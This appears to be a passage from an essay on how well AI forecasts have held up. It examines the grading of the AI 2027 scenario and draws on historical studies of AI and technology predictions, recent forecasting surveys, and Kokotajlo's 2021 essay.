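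Naam finds that the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times too long (about seven doublings) when compared with the figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. He acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team defined task lengths in METR's way and said there might be a large gap between that measure and real work. The pace of 1.04 is therefore a fair score for the team's prediction, but weak evidence that a company will soon be able to do without its engineers.

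### Changed criteria

A forecast's grade can be misleading if the grader didn't use the original test. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". One of them was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs. The post cited Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 62%, but that was on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Aaron Staley pointed out the switch, and the post now acknowledges it. The revision had raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it is hard to tell whether the switch made the prediction look better or worse.

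The two gradings also used different results for SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project gave the best score in mid-2025 as 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, while *Checking in on AI-2027* gave the same model 80%. The post counted scores achieved by making several attempts at each problem and submitting the most promising one. A commenter doubted that these scores should count, partly because nobody knew how much the extra attempts cost. The original prediction did not specify whether they counted, so each side could choose the score it preferred.

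The AI Futures Project's result for time horizons has a similar problem. The graph it originally shared contained an error. The pace was only 0.66 against that graph, but 1.04 against a corrected path from the same model. The group was right to report both numbers, since 0.66 is the score for the forecast readers saw in 2025 and 1.04 is the score for the model behind it.

The target for the end of 2026 is also unclear. The older model gives a horizon of three working weeks for a world moving at the scenario's speed, while the group's newer model gives about a year, which is about four doublings longer. A reader asked which of them was the prediction. A grader who chose between them after seeing the result could score a large miss as a success.

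The group's largest error in August was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter replied that most people had not heard about the attack on Hugging Face or had dismissed it as hype, and that the group probably noticed only the kind of people who react to AI news. Lifland and colleagues agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

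Someone had also suggested leaving public opinion out of the calculation because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. This makes sense for estimating dates, and the commenter accepted it. But the group raised the idea only after the prediction had failed, and the change would move the estimated dates earlier. The prediction should stay in the record as a miss, even if the group no longer uses it to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

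### Forgotten misses and generous grades

In August the AI Futures Project removed old predictions from its calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. A forecaster estimating the current pace has good reason to prefer recent data. However, scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, so removing that prediction probably raised the average. Removing the predictions about computing power probably lowered it, because most of them had come true. A separate list of every prediction and its first grade would keep the removed predictions on record.

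Vague predictions are easier to score as correct. *AI 2027* said that developers would update their models "frequently", and a reader who had expected daily or weekly updates would have given that prediction a B or B minus. The scenario also put China about six months behind the best American models. One version of the August update gave the gap as four months and another as seven, and both rated the prediction basically right. The group could accept either result because it had not fixed a margin of error in advance.

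Another reader thought the grade for the prediction about biological weapons was too generous. The group had called it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, but the reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing stricter safeguards. The evidence on whether AI could help a novice through the laboratory work was also thin.

Forecasters are more likely to be generous when they grade their own predictions. The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions from *AI 2027* and their grades so that others could check them. It also graded more strictly than *Checking in on AI-2027*, which called the predictions "substantially vindicated" even though its writer had no part in the scenario. Commenters on that post noted that *AI 2027* came out in April, so a prediction for August that came true at the end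 of September had taken at least 20% longer than expected. Some put the delay at 33% to 60%. An independent grader is useful, but two who follow a written rule would be better.

### Credit for the obvious

A correct prediction deserves little credit if almost everyone would have made it. *AI 2027* predicted that AI companies would write documents describing how their models should behave. Companies were already doing so, and the AI Futures Project admits that the prediction was easy.

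Most of the scenario's early predictions have the same problem. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that even a hardcore sceptic would not have expected a much slower 2025. Another, who was willing to accept that label, said his technical expectations did not differ significantly from the scenario's until the start of 2027. If an event is 80% likely under both the scenario and its critics' forecasts, seeing it happen does not help to tell which is right about what comes later.

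The post's writer replied that nobody seemed to have published rival predictions for the same benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's grading does mention one useful comparison, a survey in which forecasters predicted AI's progress during 2025. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as *AI 2027* was. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027* came within about 10% of OpenAI's. The two revenue predictions don't cover the same companies, but revenue is still the scenario's best claim to have predicted something other forecasters missed.

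## What past forecasts of AI got right and wrong

One scenario is too small a sample to show how well people forecast AI. Researchers have checked larger collections of old forecasts, some about AI and some about technology in general.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

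Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years, but a wait of 16 to 25 years was unusually common. It appeared in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

Predicting that AI is about twenty years away suits a researcher because it is soon enough to make the work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

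Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts from experts. People develop good judgement on tasks they repeat and get quick feedback on, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out how accurate the prediction was. Progress from steady work is also much easier to predict than progress that needs a new idea. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

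### The misread spreadsheet

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster arrived at the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts.

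An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter whom AI researchers accused of inventing quotations, was classified as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error.

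Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though some are very small. The table can't show whether the AGI researchers know more than the others or chose to work on AGI because they already thought it was close.

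AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that leaves out duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adds a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who made public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with surprising views are more likely to publish them.

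Muehlhauser found another reason not to treat such predictions as independent. About 70% of the individual forecasts he looked at came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old ones with new ones, since a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 is old but hasn't failed yet. In the cleaned data, forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI, though all six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

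Until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can be proved too early but not too late. Good's guess of 1978 has failed, but nobody can yet show that a guess of 2100 is wrong in the other direction. A list of failed predictions will therefore make forecasters look too optimistic even if most of them are too pessimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* infers from the huge spread of dates that many individual predictions must be inaccurate, but adds that the whole distribution could still be informative. By Armstrong's reading, the median predicted date is 2030, so it is too early to say whether the median was right.

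Forecasters did better when they had something to measure. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among AI forecasts and suggest that the precise target may explain why. The forecast also looked only two years ahead, whereas Herbert Simon tried to predict the same event in 1957, when there was hardly any trend to extend.

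### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Studies of technology forecasts in general can draw on more forecasts whose outcomes are known. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the 20th century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in any other field.

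*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast period made a statistically significant difference. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts covering up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

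Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about dates. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all, though often not when the experts expected. For the Automated Coder, this would mean relying on AI researchers to judge whether present methods can produce one, and more on measured trends to estimate the date.

A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), supports part of this. It collected forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on subjects from spacecraft to population. The researchers were able to check 435 of them, and 152 (about 35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

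| Method | Forecasts checked | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

This ranking depends heavily on a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the 80 numerical trends, and 19 of those 28 succeeded. Without that document, the success rate for numerical trends drops from 48% to 37%, slightly below the rate for mathematical models. NASA may have been good at extending trends or had easier things to predict.

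Unlike the earlier study, Mullins found no real decline in accuracy over longer periods. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for forecasts of more than twenty years. The 30% rule favors longer forecasts, because a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine years and still count as correct. By the same rule, OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, set 29 months ahead, would count as correct if the researcher arrived between July 2027 and December 2028.

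Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable verdict, rating overall accuracy as "quite high". They asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 statements about the year 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects.

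This test was easier to pass than the others. A technology counted if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, even if it had appeared many years earlier, and assessors could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti reasonably did not require armies to be using the technology, since that can depend on whether there is a war. But it is much easier to predict correctly that something will exist by a certain date than to predict when it will arrive.

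These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a study that Kott and Perconti describe, 13 of 18 thirty-year predictions about mental health care (72%) were right. But each prediction had only two possible outcomes, so someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that studies of past forecasts are hard to learn much from, including the Mullins study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a 50% success rate could reflect either good calibration or wild overconfidence. Many also used vague words. One 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

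The same bad wording makes it hard to tell whether forecasts lose their accuracy beyond a few years. Open Philanthropy thinks the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts carefully worded political and economic questions. Their accuracy fell toward chance as they looked about five years ahead, though by less than people often claim. Hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005.

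### Forecasts of a single year

Recent AI forecasts avoid many of these problems because they cover named tests and short periods. For the AI 2025 survey, 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest predicted how AI would change by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

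| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
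| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected very fast progress on the tests and were mostly right. Their prediction for FrontierMath looks particularly impressive, but those who answered later could already see that OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to about 24%. The near-perfect result for RE-Bench is less certain because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. Better models may have existed.

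Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. Others called the test hard and did not extend the trend in past scores. On RE-Bench, a few forecasters predicted scores above the theoretical maximum.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closer to but still well below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

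The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. The ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models can do.

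The best-documented error so far in forecasts for 2026 is an underestimate, like the Cybench one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, found that they had expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026, and it reached 33%. The panel's answers to another question may overestimate progress. That question described possible futures, and critics complained that even its slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Experts who expected less might have given faster forecasts than they otherwise would have.

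### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is one of the few staged AI forecasts whose dates have all arrived. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with a story for each year up to 2026. At the time, few people outside the field had used GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given.

Kokotajlo expected large companies to build systems that combine many calls to a language model to do one task. He foresaw heavy investment in products that didn't quite work, and long arguments about whether the models understood anything. He also expected people to dismiss alarming behaviour by the models because chatbots say strange things. All of this happened. He also described something similar to models that reason at length before answering.

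Other predictions were less accurate. He predicted that AI would match expert players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival political zones, including separate ones for the American left and right. Some Americans have moved to platforms that share their politics, but the largest platforms still serve both sides.

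His forecast of a quiet 2024, with no substantially bigger models, is harder to grade. Some readers count it as a success because the year felt slow to many people. But the year ended with o3's jump on FrontierMath, so progress continued even if model size was no longer the main reason for it.

Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought his 2021 essay seemed about right when he wrote it. This makes the essay less remarkable as a prediction, but better evidence that people who followed language models closely at the time could foresee several years of AI development fairly well. Most of the public had not noticed where AI was heading. By 2025 many more people were following the field, and one reader who admired the earlier essay found nothing surprising in *AI 2027*.

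The 2021 essay mostly extended ordinary growth and described how society would react, whereas *AI 2027* also predicts what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo therefore considers *AI 2027* more speculative, and says it would be a huge achievement if it looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 essay did in 2025.

### Experts, trained forecasters and platforms

Expertise in a subject or in forecasting has helped in some comparisons, but no group has consistently been best at predicting AI progress. In 2025, researchers found that both biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) had drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. Most respondents to the AI 2025 survey also underestimated OpenAI's risk rating.

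In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts for general AI on forecasting platforms have changed a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even for a version of the question that requires robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for its weaker definition and October 2032 for its stronger one, so the stronger date had become about two years later.

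These movements show that Metaculus forecasts respond to news, but not that they are accurate. Forecasts of around 2070 and around 2030 can't both be close to the real date. Metaculus has an extensive record on other subjects, but its questions about general AI have not resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Which way the errors lean

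Technology forecasters as a whole seem to predict events too early about as often as too late, as both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found. AI's early optimists expected progress decades too soon, but in the last few years forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Whether AI forecasts turn out too high or too low depends on what people are predicting. In 2025 forecasters were close on most tests of AI ability, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Early grades of *AI 2027* were similarly mixed, though its forecast of OpenAI's revenue was close. Two sets of forecasts are too few to establish a rule, especially since they came from people with similar views and the same year's events affected both.

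Part of the difference comes from the measures. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, though it can be up to 88 points too high. Revenue has no upper limit, so a forecast of it can be too low by any amount. The question about public concern asked for the country's single biggest problem, so someone very worried about AI could still answer "inflation".

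Forecasts of social and economic effects also have less data to draw on. Developers publish benchmark scores with every new model, while good figures on how AI changes people's work take longer to produce. In Mullins' data, only 18% of long-range forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology. Most of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods, which may explain part of the gap.

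### From next year's scores to distant stages

Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree more about what high scores mean than about how fast scores will rise. Lifland thinks an AI with high scores would be close to automating research. Erdil thinks AI could do very well on such tests and still lack much of what a job requires, so he has argued that AGI is decades away.

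Even forecasters who agree on what the scores mean can predict different dates from trends that look similar at first. Suppose one expects time horizons to double every four months and another every five, both starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. After a year, the first expects about 25 hours and the second about 16. METR's tests are unreliable at those lengths, so both forecasters could reasonably claim success. But if an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, their predicted dates for it are more than nine months apart.

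A better test would use near-term questions on which the two views differ. Lifland and Erdil could each predict how many software engineers the leading AI companies will employ at the end of 2027, or how often those engineers will have to correct their agents' work. The results would still not settle when AGI will arrive, but they would be better evidence about it than another accurate benchmark forecast.
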